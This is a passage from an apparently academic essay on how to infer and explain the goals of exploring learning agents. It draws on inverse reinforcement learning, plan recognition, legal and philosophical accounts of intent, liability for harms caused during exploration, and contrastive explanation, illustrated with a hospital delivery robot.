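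N is the total number of choices the agent will make, and n is the number of times it tried the option before dropping it. With 10,000 choices and rewards between 0 and 1, an option the agent dropped after 100 trials is about 0.86 worse than the best option, and one it dropped after 400 trials is about 0.43 worse.

The idea also works for upper confidence bound rules, although these never drop an option for good. In the earlier three-action example, the UCB1 agent tried C five times in a row and then returned to A. Just before the fifth try, C's allowance for uncertainty exceeded A's by 0.83, and the agent chose C. After that try, the difference was 0.76, and the agent chose A. An observer could therefore infer, without seeing any rewards, that C's average was between 0.76 and 0.83 below A's. The actual gap between the averages was 0.8.

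Guo and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, almost as fast as if the observer had seen the rewards. They also prove that no method can do much better. More exploration therefore makes the agent's values easier to infer, and the worst options are the hardest to measure because the agent soon stops trying them. The researchers confirmed both patterns in simulations, including one based on battery-charging experiments, in which the options were charging protocols and the reward was battery life.

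The observer must know which rule the agent follows. If only the constants in the rule are unknown, the observer can still tell, for example, that one option is twice as far below the best as another, but not how far below either is. An estimate based only on how often the agent tried each option, without the details of the rule, has an error that never disappears. Guo and colleagues leave randomised rules for future work, so their method doesn't cover epsilon-greedy agents or Thompson sampling.

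### Inferring goals from changes in the policy

Agents with neural-network policies usually learn by adjusting the network's parameters a little at a time, in the direction that most increases expected reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer the reward from these adjustments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as trip time and battery level, and search for the weights that best predict each change in the policy.

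With two corridors and a simple policy, the calculation is

change in ln(p / (1 − p)) = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (value of left − value of straight on)

where p is the probability of turning left. Suppose p falls from 0.60 to 0.55 in one update and the learning rate is 0.1. The left side of the equation is −0.205, so left must be worth about 8.5 points less than straight on. The robot still turns left more often than not, and an observer who looked only at frequencies would infer the opposite preference. But the observer has to estimate p from behaviour, and with only 100 trips before and after the update, a fall of this size could easily be due to chance.

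Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on a grid with five kinds of area, each with its own reward. It recovered the reward weights of four learners, including some that did not follow the assumed update rule. An earlier method, which assumed that the learner's policy constantly improves, failed on one of the four. In two simulated robot tasks, the researchers left out the first ten learning steps, which were too noisy. The method found useful rewards in both tasks, although a new agent trained on the inferred reward learned more slowly in one.

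They also point out that watching a learner can reveal what she wants to avoid. A driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations and shows which ones she then avoids, while an expert may never enter them.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) represent the reward with a neural network instead of assuming that it is a weighted sum of known features. A single run contains too little behaviour to estimate the agent's policy at that time, so they group neighbouring runs into bundles and estimate one policy per bundle. Larger bundles provide more data but mix policies that differ more.

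The researchers used bundles of 15 runs from an agent that made 5,000 runs on a seven-by-seven grid. The inferred reward identified the goal square, and a new agent trained on it scored as well as the original. The first 750 runs were enough to show the reward's rough shape. When they repeated the estimation ten times, the results varied most for squares the agent had rarely visited. The method requires a small, known learning rate, which an engineer may know but an onlooker will not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a way to track the reward in real time, but the observer needs to see the agent's successive parameter estimates.

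### What an observer can and cannot recover

All these methods rely on fairly specific assumptions about how the agent learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. They consider two kinds of learner.

The first is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward an agent has lost by not always taking the best action. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as it makes more choices. UCB1 has this property. An epsilon-greedy agent also has it if its ε shrinks at a suitable rate, but not if ε stays constant.

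Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the best action of a no-regret learning agent by guessing that it is whichever action the agent took last. The guess is wrong after an exploratory action, but exploratory actions that lose reward become rarer over time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's guesses lose at most one point more in total than the agent loses. A similar result holds if the agent moves among several states and the observer makes a separate guess for each state.

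They also prove that no method can recover the full reward function of every no-regret learner. An agent that always takes the same action has no regret if that action is the only one worth anything, or if all the actions are equally good. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so observing it for longer cannot show which is true.

The second kind of learner converges to a Boltzmann (softmax) policy. Its value estimates approach the true values, but its temperature stays fixed, so it continues to take worse actions with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. The researchers prove that an observer who knows the temperature can recover the differences between the rewards by applying the earlier frequency formula to the whole record. The early choices distort the estimate less as the record grows. Suppose the robot chooses between the corridors at random for 100 trips and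 then goes straight 73% of the time, as a softmax agent with a temperature of 10 would if the true difference were 10 points. The estimated difference is 8.9 points after 1,000 trips and 9.9 after 10,000.

This guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action, and it is weaker if some actions are very rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can also predict the learner's eventual action probabilities, with a total error that grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices. They prove that if this conjecture is true, a similar bound holds for the best action. An accurate estimate of the reward is already enough to identify a nearly optimal action in the long run, so the main open question is whether the stronger bounds hold.

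| Type of learner | Best action | Full reward function | Eventual action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved recoverable | Proved unrecoverable in general | Proved unrecoverable in general |
| Converging to a Boltzmann policy | Stronger bound conjectured | Proved recoverable, apart from a constant added to all rewards | Conjectured recoverable |

The impossibility result is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues, who recover the size of the gaps from agents that also have no regret, because their observer knows more about the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require a method that works for every no-regret learner, including one that never tries the alternatives. Guo and colleagues' observer knows that the agent follows a particular rule that keeps testing each option until the evidence against it is strong enough.

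Guo and colleagues give an example of a no-regret learner whose rewards an observer cannot recover. It explores at random for a period fixed in advance, then sticks with the option that has the highest average reward. The length of the period does not depend on the rewards, so an observer cannot learn from it how much worse the rejected options are. The robot that tried the left corridor 12 times could have been following such a rule. An observer who doesn't know the rule can infer that the robot came to prefer going straight on, but not by how much.

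### Separating exploration from disengagement in mice

Another approach is to divide the record into periods and infer a separate reward function for each. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) applied this to 64 sessions with nine thirsty mice. Each mouse chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once the mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout.

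The model assumes that a mouse switches among a few hidden states, each with its own reward function and softmax policy. The researchers do not label in advance when the mouse is in each state. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which state the mouse was in at each choice and estimating the reward function for each state. The researchers fitted the model with three states.

| State, as the researchers named it | Typical behaviour | Share of correct choices |
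|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after getting water, switches after an error | 0.86 |
| Disengaged | Stays after getting water, chooses at random after an error | 0.64 |
| Exploration | Switches sides whether or not it got water | 0.56 |
| All choices | | 0.74 |

These figures measure how well the mice chose, not how accurately the model identified their states. The shares for the disengaged and exploration states are too close, given their uncertainty, to distinguish the two on their own. After getting water, however, a disengaged mouse stayed where it was, while an exploring mouse tried the other side. Exploration usually lasted only a few choices and occurred mostly just after the water had moved. It was more likely then if the mouse had been in the exploitation state just before, which suggests that the mouse was engaged in the task and not careless.

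An explainer could use the same approach to separate exploring from idling in an artificial agent. But these names should be treated with caution, because two states fitted the data about as well as three, and the researchers chose three partly because they were easier to interpret biologically. The model also represents exploration as a temporary reward for switching sides. It shows when the mice behaved this way, but does not establish that they switched in order to learn something.

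### Finding the plan behind trial and error

Researchers in plan recognition, who infer a person's plan from a sequence of actions, face the same problem in educational software. Gal, Reddy and colleagues (2012) explain in *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains* that classical methods assume that a person follows a single overall plan, whereas students using TinkerPlots, a program for learning statistics, switch between plans, make mistakes and try things that lead nowhere.

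Gal and colleagues start from "recipes", which are experts' descriptions of the steps that solve a problem. Their algorithms look for sets of actions that fit a recipe, even if other actions come between them, and combine these into larger steps. The algorithms treat any action that does not fit as extraneous. Finding the best fit can take too long to be practical, so the researchers compared exhaustive methods with faster ones that can miss a plan. The fast methods came within 4% of the exhaustive ones on data from school students, but were 25% behind on data from adults.

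Amir and Gal extended the approach to a virtual chemistry laboratory in *Plan Recognition in Virtual Laboratories* (2011). In one exercise, students had to prepare nitric acid with a concentration of 7 M (moles per litre). One student put 400 ml of 15.4 M acid in a flask and added 510 ml of water, which brought the concentration down to 6.77 M. The student then added 10, 10 and 5 ml of acid, checking the concentration along the way, and reached 7 M.

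In Amir and Gal's recipes, a student can repeat a step any number of times, so their algorithm groups the additions of acid into one step of the solution. A method designed to recognize efficient solutions might classify the last three additions as errors. Amir and Gal's algorithm can also exclude failed attempts and unrelated experiments from the main plan. It correctly inferred the students' plans in every case evaluated, across three problems.

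These methods separate useful actions from the rest, but they do not by themselves distinguish exploration from mistakes, since both can fall outside the plan. They also require recipes, just as a policy graph requires desires. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017) describes a way to reduce the remaining ambiguity by asking the student about her strategy while she works. An engineer cannot rely on asking a robot, but can run the disclosure test or the remaining-choices test for a similar purpose.

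### Reporting an inferred goal

An explainer who infers an agent's goals should use the whole learning record and keep the actions in order. The first 20 corridor trips suggested the wrong preference, and the last 80 gave no information about the size of the preference. Order matters because 12 left turns followed by 88 trips straight on mean something different from 12 left turns scattered among the 100 trips.

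The explainer should also state which learning rule the inference assumes, and preferably check it against the agent's code. If the rule is uncertain, repeating the calculation under another plausible rule shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. Sivakumar and colleagues' repeated estimates help find states with too little data, but they all assume the same kind of learner, so they could agree closely and still be wrong.

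Finally, the explainer should report a range of possible goals when the record is consistent with more than one. In Kim and colleagues' method for calculating this range, the observer sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator might be losing by not behaving optimally, then keeps every reward function under which the loss stays within that limit. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set.

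The observer can treat the early and late parts of the robot's record as two demonstrators. Suppose the observer allows an average loss of up to 8 points per trip while the robot is exploring. The robot turned left on 60% of the first 20 trips, so going straight can be worth at most about 13 points (8/0.6) more than turning left. It went straight in the other 40%, so turning left can be worth at most 20 points (8/0.4) more than going straight. These trips alone do not show which corridor is better.

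If the observer allows a loss of only 1 point per trip over the last 80 trips, when the robot always went straight on, left can be worth at most 1 point more. The combined range runs from straight on being 13 points better to left being 1 point better, which contains the true difference of 10 points. The range depends on the two limits on loss, so the explainer should report them with it. If the observer had also allowed an average loss of only 1 point per trip during the exploration, the range would have excluded the true difference.

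## Deciding whether exploration is intentional

A nurse who asks whether the robot turned left on purpose could be asking whether it intended to turn, whether it intended the result of turning, or whether it intended to learn something. These questions can have different answers. For example, a cook who bites into an unfamiliar berry intends to bite it and to find out how it tastes, but if the berry is bitter, she didn't intend the bitterness.

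### The explorer and the long shot

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) draws on criminal law, mostly British and American, to define intent for programs that learn their own behaviour. Ashton doubts that an agent choosing actions at random early in training intends their results, because the point of exploring is to find out what those results are.

Whether an agent intends a result doesn't depend on how likely that result is. Ashton cites a legal example, the Cowardly Jackal, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he kills his target, he intended the death. If low odds ruled out intent, people could attempt unlikely killings with impunity. Like the assassin, a gambler acts to bring about a particular result, whereas an explorer has a question that any of several results would answer.

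Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have chosen a different action.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or else, by its own estimate, another action was less likely to cause it.

The second half of the last condition is for cases where the aim is unclear. If someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires, a court will infer the aim from the choice. But the same inference gives the wrong result for explorers. Suppose the delivery robot has made a few trips each way and estimates that it is late on 50% of trips through the left corridor and 20% of trips straight on. If it then explores the left corridor and arrives late, it meets all four conditions, so it counts as having directly intended to be late. This contradicts what Ashton says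 about explorers.

Ashton's remark therefore applies only to an agent that has no expectations yet. For any other explorer, an engineer should determine the aim from the program where possible. The robot's reward function penalises lateness, so there is no need to guess from its choice of corridor whether lateness was its aim. The third condition also excludes many agents because, as Ashton notes, some learning methods never explicitly predict the results of an action. For example, a value estimate of 50 for the left corridor doesn't contain a prediction that a bed will be in the way.

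### If the information came anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She intends their growth because she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

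Expressed as a formula, the condition is

expected reward of the chosen action ≤ expected reward of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

An agent may have several reasons that are sufficient only together, so the definition allows a set of outcomes. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent causes each outcome, so an outcome that would have happened whatever the agent did doesn't count as intended.

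The earlier slot-machine example shows how this applies to exploration. Machine A pays 1 point with a known chance of 0.6, and machine B pays 1 point with an unknown chance that averages 0.5. With four choices left, the player starts with B, which gives her an expected total of 2.433 points. The table shows the total she could expect from starting with A if she were guaranteed various results of trying B.

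| What she is guaranteed if she starts with A | Expected total | As good as starting with B? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | No |
| The points B would have paid, in place of A's | 2.3 | No |
| Knowledge of whether B would have paid | 2.533 | Yes |

The player therefore intends to learn about B. She doesn't intend to win the point that B might give her on the first try, although she would be glad to have it. Her ultimate aim is to win points later, and the information is a means to that. Ward and colleagues count such means as intended, and so does Ashton if they are necessary steps towards an intended result.

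The gambler, by contrast, does intend to win. She has one choice left, needs 3 points for her bus fare, and picks machine C, which has a known 0.05 chance of paying 10 points. If she were sure to receive the 10 points whenever C would have paid them, whichever machine she chose, A would be just as good. The law likewise accepts that a person can intend an unlikely result.

### Which exploring agents pass

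An observer often can't read an agent's values, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the definition, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its route.

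The same method can show whether the delivery robot intends to learn. If a second robot is about to drive down the left corridor and will share its trip time before the next delivery, the first robot will get the information whichever way it goes. A robot that plans for later reward and knows about this arrangement has no further reason to turn left. Epsilon-greedy and softmax robots turn left as often as before, so neither intended to learn.

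UCB1 and Thompson sampling are harder to classify. They respond only to what is already in the robot's record, so the promised report makes no difference on this one trip. But if the second robot reports every day, its trips enter the record, the uncertainty shrinks, and the first robot stops or almost stops turning left. These rules therefore pass only if the observer looks at a long run of trips rather than a single choice.

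| How the robot explores | Report promised before the next delivery | Reports added to its record every day |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for later reward | Stops | Stops |
| UCB1 or Thompson sampling | No change | Stops or almost stops |
| Epsilon-greedy or softmax | No change | No change |

As in the disclosure test, the reports must leave the left corridor's estimate where it was.

An agent watching a noisy television would have no reason to stay if it could see the same unpredictable pictures elsewhere. It therefore intends to experience the surprise that its designers reward, but does not intend to learn.

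Passing the behavioural test is limited evidence of intent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, because many things change their behaviour when their surroundings change. They prove that the behavioural and value-based definitions agree for agents that choose the best policy under every possible intervention and change their policy only to gain reward, but UCB1 does not meet both conditions. An intervention can also change more than the observer meant to change. In one of their demonstrations, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have caused the refusal.

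### A definition that compares expected rewards

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also define when an agent intends an action itself. The agent intended the action if it had at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility, which here means expected reward. Otherwise, they treat the action as accidental.

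On this definition, an epsilon-greedy robot that rates the left corridor at 50 and the other at 60 did not intend to turn left. The player who starts with B intended to do so, because 2.433 is more than 2.4. An investigator who compared only the next rewards, 0.5 and 0.6, would wrongly call her choice an accident. The definition ignores how the choice came about, so an epsilon-greedy agent counts as having intended the greedy action even when it picked that action at random.

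Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also disagree with Ward and colleagues about outcomes. They hold that an agent that intends to affect something intends the best result it considers possible. The player who starts with B would therefore intend to win all four points, which has a one-in-five chance. They recognise that this sounds odd when results are uncertain, and suggest saying instead that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win, or that a surgeon "hopes" to cure a patient who has a 30% chance of remission. "Hopes" suits the explorer too, since she would like B to be good but can't make it so.

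Ward and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agent can intend things it cannot influence. In their example, a program recommends videos to maximise watching time, and it does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. The definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in that case, although it cannot control whether the user falls asleep. An exploring robot likewise cannot control the length of a corridor, but it can learn the length, so Ward and colleagues' definition is better for exploration.

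### Trying things and having reasons

Philosophers had already questioned whether people intend everything they try to achieve. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to steer a missile into a target in each. She knows the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets. She still aims at both because this improves her chance of hitting one.

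If she hits the first target, she does so intentionally, through her own skill and effort. But Bratman argues that she did not intend to hit it. She had the same attitude to both targets, so if she had intended to hit the first, she would also have intended to hit the second, while knowing she could not hit both. That would be irrational, yet her strategy is sensible. *Intending and Trying* examines Bratman and Tuomela's dispute over this case and concludes that each is partly right and partly wrong.

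If Bratman is right, a robot can try three new corridors in search of the quickest route without intending each of them to be the quickest. But the comparison with the player doesn't extend to lucky results. Her steering helped her missile reach its target, whereas a robot that happens to pick a quick corridor has only discovered that it is quick, because nothing the robot did made it so.

Holguín and Lederman (2023) argue in *Trying without fail* that a person can try to do something even if she believes that success is impossible. So a robot that expected a corridor to be slow could still have been trying to find a quicker way. We can deny that an epsilon-greedy robot was trying to do this because its choice of corridor did not depend on whether it might find anything.

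Another approach comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the question does not apply if, for instance, the person didn't know she was doing the thing, or knew only because she noticed herself doing it.

A hospital porter who is asked why they are walking down an unfamiliar corridor might answer, "To see where it goes." This is an ordinary reason, and it means the purpose of the walk is to learn. The porter might also answer, "For no particular reason." In saying this, the porter still accepts the question, so an idle action can be intentional. But Anscombe argues in *Intention* that if this were the only answer people ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

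The robot's random pick differs from the porter's idle choice because she knows that she is going left without having to observe it, and nothing in the robot corresponds to this knowledge. An engineer can find the cause of the robot's turn in the log, but that is closer to finding the cause of a twitch. On a strict reading of Anscombe's account, even a robot that plans its exploration doesn't act intentionally, because planning doesn't give it this kind of knowledge either. Her account is more useful here for its point that an action is intentional only under a description. Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with the same blow. Similarly, a robot could intentionally collect information about a corridor and unintentionally block a patient's way with the same turn.

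### Epistemic actions in Tetris

People don't always know that they are seeking information. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied this in Tetris, a video game in which the player moves and rotates falling shapes to fill rows. They distinguish pragmatic actions, which bring someone physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which make something easier to find out or work out. One of their examples of an epistemic action is scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite.

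Although Tetris players have very little time, they rotated shapes with four distinct orientations more than the 1.5 times that should be needed on average. They sometimes started within a tenth of a second, before the whole shape had appeared. Rotating a shape as it enters the screen reveals its hidden parts 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does.

Kirsh and Maglio considered whether these rotations were false starts by players who had begun to carry out a plan too soon. False starts would not explain which shapes the players rotated. When the visible part of a shape was ambiguous but its column identified it, players rotated it no more often than shapes they could identify immediately. They rotated more often when neither the visible part nor the column identified the shape, which is when rotating would give them information. Yet no player reported noticing that different shapes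 start in different columns.

A second habit is even harder to explain as progress towards the goal. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the shape away from its intended column to the side wall and back. This let them check the column by counting squares from the wall. They did it mainly before long drops, when the column is hardest to judge by eye. Experts dropped shapes from an average height of 15.7 squares, but from 20.1 squares after this check.

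Rotating a shape on the screen can also replace rotating it in the mind. A player can turn a shape by 90 degrees with a key press in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimate, from a pilot study of only three players, that doing this mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio also acknowledge that one rotation can both help a player think and help place the shape, which makes it hard to prove why the player made it. Results from later studies conflict on whether such actions become more or less common as players improve.

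The early rotations still show that an action can depend closely on what it will reveal even if the person couldn't give that as her reason. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition could count these rotations as intentional, but a definition that requires the agent to know its reason would not. If the game showed every shape in full from the start, rotations made only to reveal hidden parts should disappear. Directed exploration by a robot is similar in this respect, and calling it an epistemic action doesn't require assuming that the robot is aware of anything.

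Moving a shape to the wall and back leaves the game as it was, apart from the lost time. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that the states in a model of planning must include what the player knows. Most policy graphs lack this information.

### Whose intention is it?

One could object that only the designers intended anything, because they chose the reward function and the exploration rule, and the robot merely follows them. Ashton agrees that an algorithm's creator typically sets its aim.

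A court reasoned in this way about trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case that Ashton discusses. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the going rate. The seller's program had used a price that its programmer had set nine months earlier for when no market data were available. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. The legal commentator Yeo thinks that a program that learns its behaviour might call for different legal rules, which would treat it as the programmer's agent.

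The objection is largely correct for an epsilon-greedy robot, as we can see by applying Ward and colleagues' definition to the designers. If they were guaranteed equally good information about every corridor without random turns, they would have no reason to set ε above zero. They intended the robot to learn and chose random turns as the means, but they didn't intend this particular turn, which they could not have predicted.

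The objection is less convincing for a robot that plans its exploration. Its designers intended it to collect useful information, but the robot's own record determined that the left corridor was worth trying today rather than the right one. An explanation that mentioned only the designers would leave this out. It also isn't clear why an aim's origin should matter, since an employee can intend to carry out a task that somebody else set. Ashton argues that intent need not require a human mind, citing crows that make hooks to retrieve food and companies that commit crimes, but concedes that companies consist of people. An explainer who doubts that robots have intentions can still report that the turn depended on what the robot could learn.

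If training has ended, the robot can no longer learn, and the engineers forgot to turn off its random choices, then neither the robot nor the engineers intended the turn to teach it anything.

### Harm caused while exploring

The robot explores the left corridor at a busy time and knocks over a patient. Neither the robot nor its designers aimed to hurt anyone, but the law holds people responsible for some harms they didn't aim to cause.

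Ashton describes three relevant categories. Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain if she achieves her purpose. Someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb is unreliable, because the passengers will almost certainly die if it works. Recklessness is consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence requires only that the person should have known of the risk, whether or not she did.

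Exploration could involve oblique intent if causing damage is part of how the agent learns. If a robot can learn how strong a glass door is only by driving into it until it breaks, anyone who knowingly gives it that task obliquely intends the breakage. Ward and colleagues' definition would not count the damage if it were only a side effect, because they deliberately limit intent to desired outcomes and the means to them. Their definition can therefore help explain a robot's choice, but it is too narrow for deciding who is responsible for the consequences.

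Most harm from exploration is a matter of risk. Suppose that each exploratory turn has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone, and the robot makes ten such turns a day. Over a year, the chance of at least one injury is

1 − 0.999^3650 = 0.97

Ashton warns of this effect in automated systems generally. The risk from one turn may seem acceptable, but the people who set the exploration rule are choosing all 3,650 turns. They may well be reckless if they have done this calculation and still release the robot into busy corridors, and they may be negligent if they never considered the risk.

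Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure blame that takes the alternatives into account:

degree of blame = (probability of harm − probability of harm under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's extra cost reduces the blame. If the robot explored only at night, the risk might be one in 20,000 per turn, or about 17% over the year. If slower learning adds a cost of 1 and N is 10, the degree of blame for exploring by day is (0.97 − 0.17) × 0.9, or about 0.7. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest figure that any of them gives.

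The probabilities can be those the designers should have had, even if they believed something different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. The doctor should be judged by the probabilities he would have assigned after reading them. Similarly, designers who never measured how often people use the left corridor are no less to blame because they assumed it was empty.

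The robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. Ashton points out that its owner therefore can't be convicted of helping or encouraging one, since the law requires somebody to have committed the crime. Any criminal case would have to depend on what the designers or the hospital did and knew. If the designers explained the risk and the hospital let the robot explore during visiting hours, the hospital's decision is the one to examine. Attention shifts to the designers if they left exploration on without telling anyone. An owner can't necessarily escape liability by avoiding the evidence, since courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

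Ashton describes a Swiss case in which artists programmed the Random Darknet Shopper to buy objects at random from illegal online markets for an exhibition, and it bought ecstasy tablets. The program had no aim of buying drugs, but the artists had chosen the markets it bought from. The prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs.

It also matters whether the robot can still learn from exploring. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, defines recklessness in terms of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. While the robot is learning, its designers can argue that better deliveries later justify the risk. If it has stopped learning, they would need to show that the random turns had some other benefit, such as getting the robot unstuck.

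## Writing the explanation

In the three-action example, the agent estimated the values of A, B and C at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, had taken C only four times before, and then took it again. Once an explainer knows which rule produced that choice, a sentence or two can usually explain it. But the wording depends on the rule, so a phrase that is true of one agent can be false of another that took the same action.

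### What each rule supports

| How the agent chose C | Explanation it supports | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | It expected more from A. It makes one choice in ten at random, and this time the random pick was C, which had a 1-in-30 chance. | Causal history |
| Softmax | It chooses by chance, with better chances for actions it expects more from. C had an 11% chance. | Causal history |
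| Thompson sampling | It expected less from C, but after so few trials C might still have been the best. It takes each action as often as that action is likely to be best, which gave C a 4% chance. | Partly a reason, partly causal history |
| UCB1 | It had taken C only four times. Its rule adds points for uncertainty, and these outweighed C's low average. | Close to a reason |
| Novelty bonus | It expected only 0.2 points from the task, but its designers also reward it for unfamiliar actions, and that reward made C the best choice. | Reason, with a causal history behind the bonus |
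| Plan to learn | It expected to lose points by taking C now and to gain more later from what it learned. | Reason |

A plan to learn fits Malle's idea of a reason best, because the agent's own calculation includes both the loss and the later gain. Suppose 10,000 choices remain, and the agent plans to take C ten times and then keep to whichever of A and C looks better. If we use the normal distributions from the Thompson sampling example and treat A's average as known, the agent expects to lose 8 points during the ten trials and gain about 18 later. The gain comes from the small chance that C turns out to be better than A. With only 1,000 choices left, the expected gain would be less than 2 points, so the same explanation would describe a bad plan.

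For UCB1, the explainer can say "because it knew little about C" but not "in order to learn about C". The agent's limited data on C affected the choice, but the formula would have given C the same score even if this had been the agent's last choice.

The epsilon-greedy and softmax agents had no reason for taking C. The explainer can cite their disposition to choose at random, and can add a clause saying why the designers built that in. Everyday verbs such as "tried", "tested" and "checked" suggest that the agent itself was looking for an answer, so "took" or "picked" is safer for a random choice.

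A novelty bonus gives the agent something to pursue, but the explainer shouldn't describe it as a wish to learn. As the noisy television showed, an agent can seek novelty without learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to choose between novelty and learning. A machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but keeps the display off permanently. Or it can play with the display, which keeps producing random colours as well as digits that the agent can influence. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing teaches it nothing about the machine.

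One of the bonuses that Viteri and colleagues analyse gives 1/√(N + 1) points for an observation the agent has already seen N times. A new observation adds 1 point, and its hundredth sighting adds 0.1. The display keeps producing several different observations, whereas an agent that inspects sees almost only zeros afterwards. They prove that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. Policies that maximise two common rewards for surprise also skip it. These results concern perfect maximisers, and a trained agent may behave differently. Still, they are a good reason to name what the bonus measures, such as rarity or surprise, instead of writing "curiosity" or "to learn".

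### "Why C rather than B?"

A listener who hears that the agent picked C at random may well ask why it picked C rather than B. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The answer to a "rather than" question should give only information about a part of that history that would have been absent if the alternative had happened. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford or Uppsala because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains would be the wrong answer, because it would also have been part of the causal history of a trip to Oxford.

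A chance event has a causal history, so we can explain why it happened. But the history up to the draw would have been the same if the draw had given B instead of C. Lewis concludes that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one outcome rather than another, whatever their probabilities.

Elliott Sober is less strict in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. On his account, a chance process can explain why one thing happened rather than another, but only if it made the thing that happened more probable than the alternative. A coin's strong bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, but the coin's probabilities don't explain this if it is fair or biased towards tails.

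Lewis and Sober agree that the epsilon-greedy rule cannot explain why the agent took C rather than A or B, because C's chance was the same as B's and far below A's. They would disagree about a softmax agent that took B when B had a 36% chance and C had 11%. Sober could say that the rule explains why the agent took B rather than C, while Lewis would say that it explains only why B was more likely.

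The listener may be satisfied with a slightly different question that does have an answer. In a medical example Sober discusses, only people with tertiary syphilis can develop paresis, though most of them never do. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, doesn't, though it doesn't explain why Jones developed paresis rather than staying free of it. In the same way, the nurse can learn why this robot sometimes turns left when the one on the next floor never does.

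| Question about an epsilon-greedy agent | Answer on Sober's account |
|---|---|
| Why did it take C rather than B? | None, because they were equally likely |
| Why did it take C rather than A? | None, because A was 28 times as likely |
| Why has it taken C at least once in 100 visits, rather than never? | Its random picks made this 97% likely |
| Why did this agent take C, rather than an otherwise identical one with ε set to zero? | Only this one makes random picks |

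*Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (Hitchcock, 1999) argues that if we can explain chance outcomes at all, we can also explain why one occurred rather than another. As Sober describes this view, a fact is relevant to "why C rather than B?" if it changes the probability that the agent took C, given that it took either B or C. Under Thompson sampling, C's short record is relevant in this sense. With four trials of C, the agent picks C in about a third of the cases where it picks either B or C. With 100 trials at the same average, it would pick C in almost none of them. Sober replies that such a fact may be relevant without explaining why the agent took C rather than B, since B was still more likely.

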